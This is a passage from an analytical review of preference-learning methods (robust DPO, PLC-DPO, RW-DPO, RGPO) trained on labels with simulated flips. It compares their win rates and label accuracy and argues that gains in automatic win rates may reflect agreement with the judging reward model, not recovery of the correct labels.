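| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered part of the loss and label smoothing made things worse, although both had the true flip rate, which a developer would have to guess in practice. In *RE-PO*'s experiments, where the true rate was unknown, robust DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO with Mistral (28.1% against 28.5%) and clearly worse with Llama (37.3% against 40.8%).

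Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, scores each label as correct, reversed or tied and mixes the three corresponding losses. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both performed steadily as more labels were flipped, but only after the second training pass. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate was 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped and 31.6% with 30% flipped. Both methods use the model's own preferences to assess labels, and those preferences are still weak early in training.

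RW-DPO can reverse a label completely, but it never did so in these runs because the chosen settings kept every label's weight at about 0.54 or higher. A label has no influence at 0.5, and at 0.54 it has at most 8% of its usual influence. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so ignoring suspicious labels was safer than reversing them. The benefits of reversal in robot training, where one rater was consistently wrong, don't carry over to scattered errors that a method can't identify reliably.

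### What a higher win rate shows

At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO's model beat the one that DPO had trained on the unflipped labels. Finding and correcting every flipped label would only have recreated the original dataset, so the extra five points must have another cause. The results after two passes at that flip rate point the same way:

| Method | Win rate | Accuracy on unflipped test comparisons | Share of the correction that fell on flipped labels |
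|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34.5% | 65.3% | – |
| Label smoothing | 29.9% | 66.9% | – |
| Robust DPO | 40.0% | 64.3% | – |
| PLC-DPO | 54.0% | 61.0% | 30% |
| RW-DPO | 55.1% | 61.2% | 51% |

The two methods with the highest win rates were the worst at predicting the original preference labels. If they had won by recovering the original labels from the flipped data, their predictions should have been more accurate.

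PLC-DPO also did as well as RW-DPO, even though its correction did not single out the flipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, Luo and colleagues found that 30% of the correction's effect fell on those labels, the share expected if it were spread at random. Cho and colleagues report better targeting in their own test with 20% of labels flipped, where the average weight on "reversed" was 0.47 for flipped labels and 0.20 for the rest. Cho and colleagues tracked the weights during training, while Luo and colleagues recalculated them from the final model, which may by then have memorised some of the flipped labels.

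One possible cause of the extra points is that the original labels were already unreliable. Cho and colleagues found that a reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Luo and colleagues used the same reward model to judge replies in their experiments. A method that gives the original labels less weight could therefore bring the trained model closer to the reward model's rankings, which would raise the trained model's win rate and lower its accuracy on the labels. All of these win rates come from automatic judges, so they don't show whether people would also prefer the trained model's replies.

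A win rate is even weaker evidence about individual raters, because it can improve about as much when the reliability scores don't describe real people. With Llama, RGPO's length-adjusted win rate was 3.0 points higher than DPO's on HelpSteer2, where the "raters" were only positions in a list, and 2.8 points higher on MultiPref, where they were real people.

To test directly whether the gain comes from knowing who gave each label, researchers could assign MultiPref's labels to the 227 rater codes at random, keep the number of labels per code the same, and train again. If the win rate stayed the same, the gain would not come from that knowledge. Neither of the MultiPref studies reports such a test.

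All four papers used public datasets, and none describes a developer relying on these estimates in production. The HelpSteer2 team used a simpler method, removing raters who often disagreed with others, but the effect of that step can't be separated from the effects of its other filtering.
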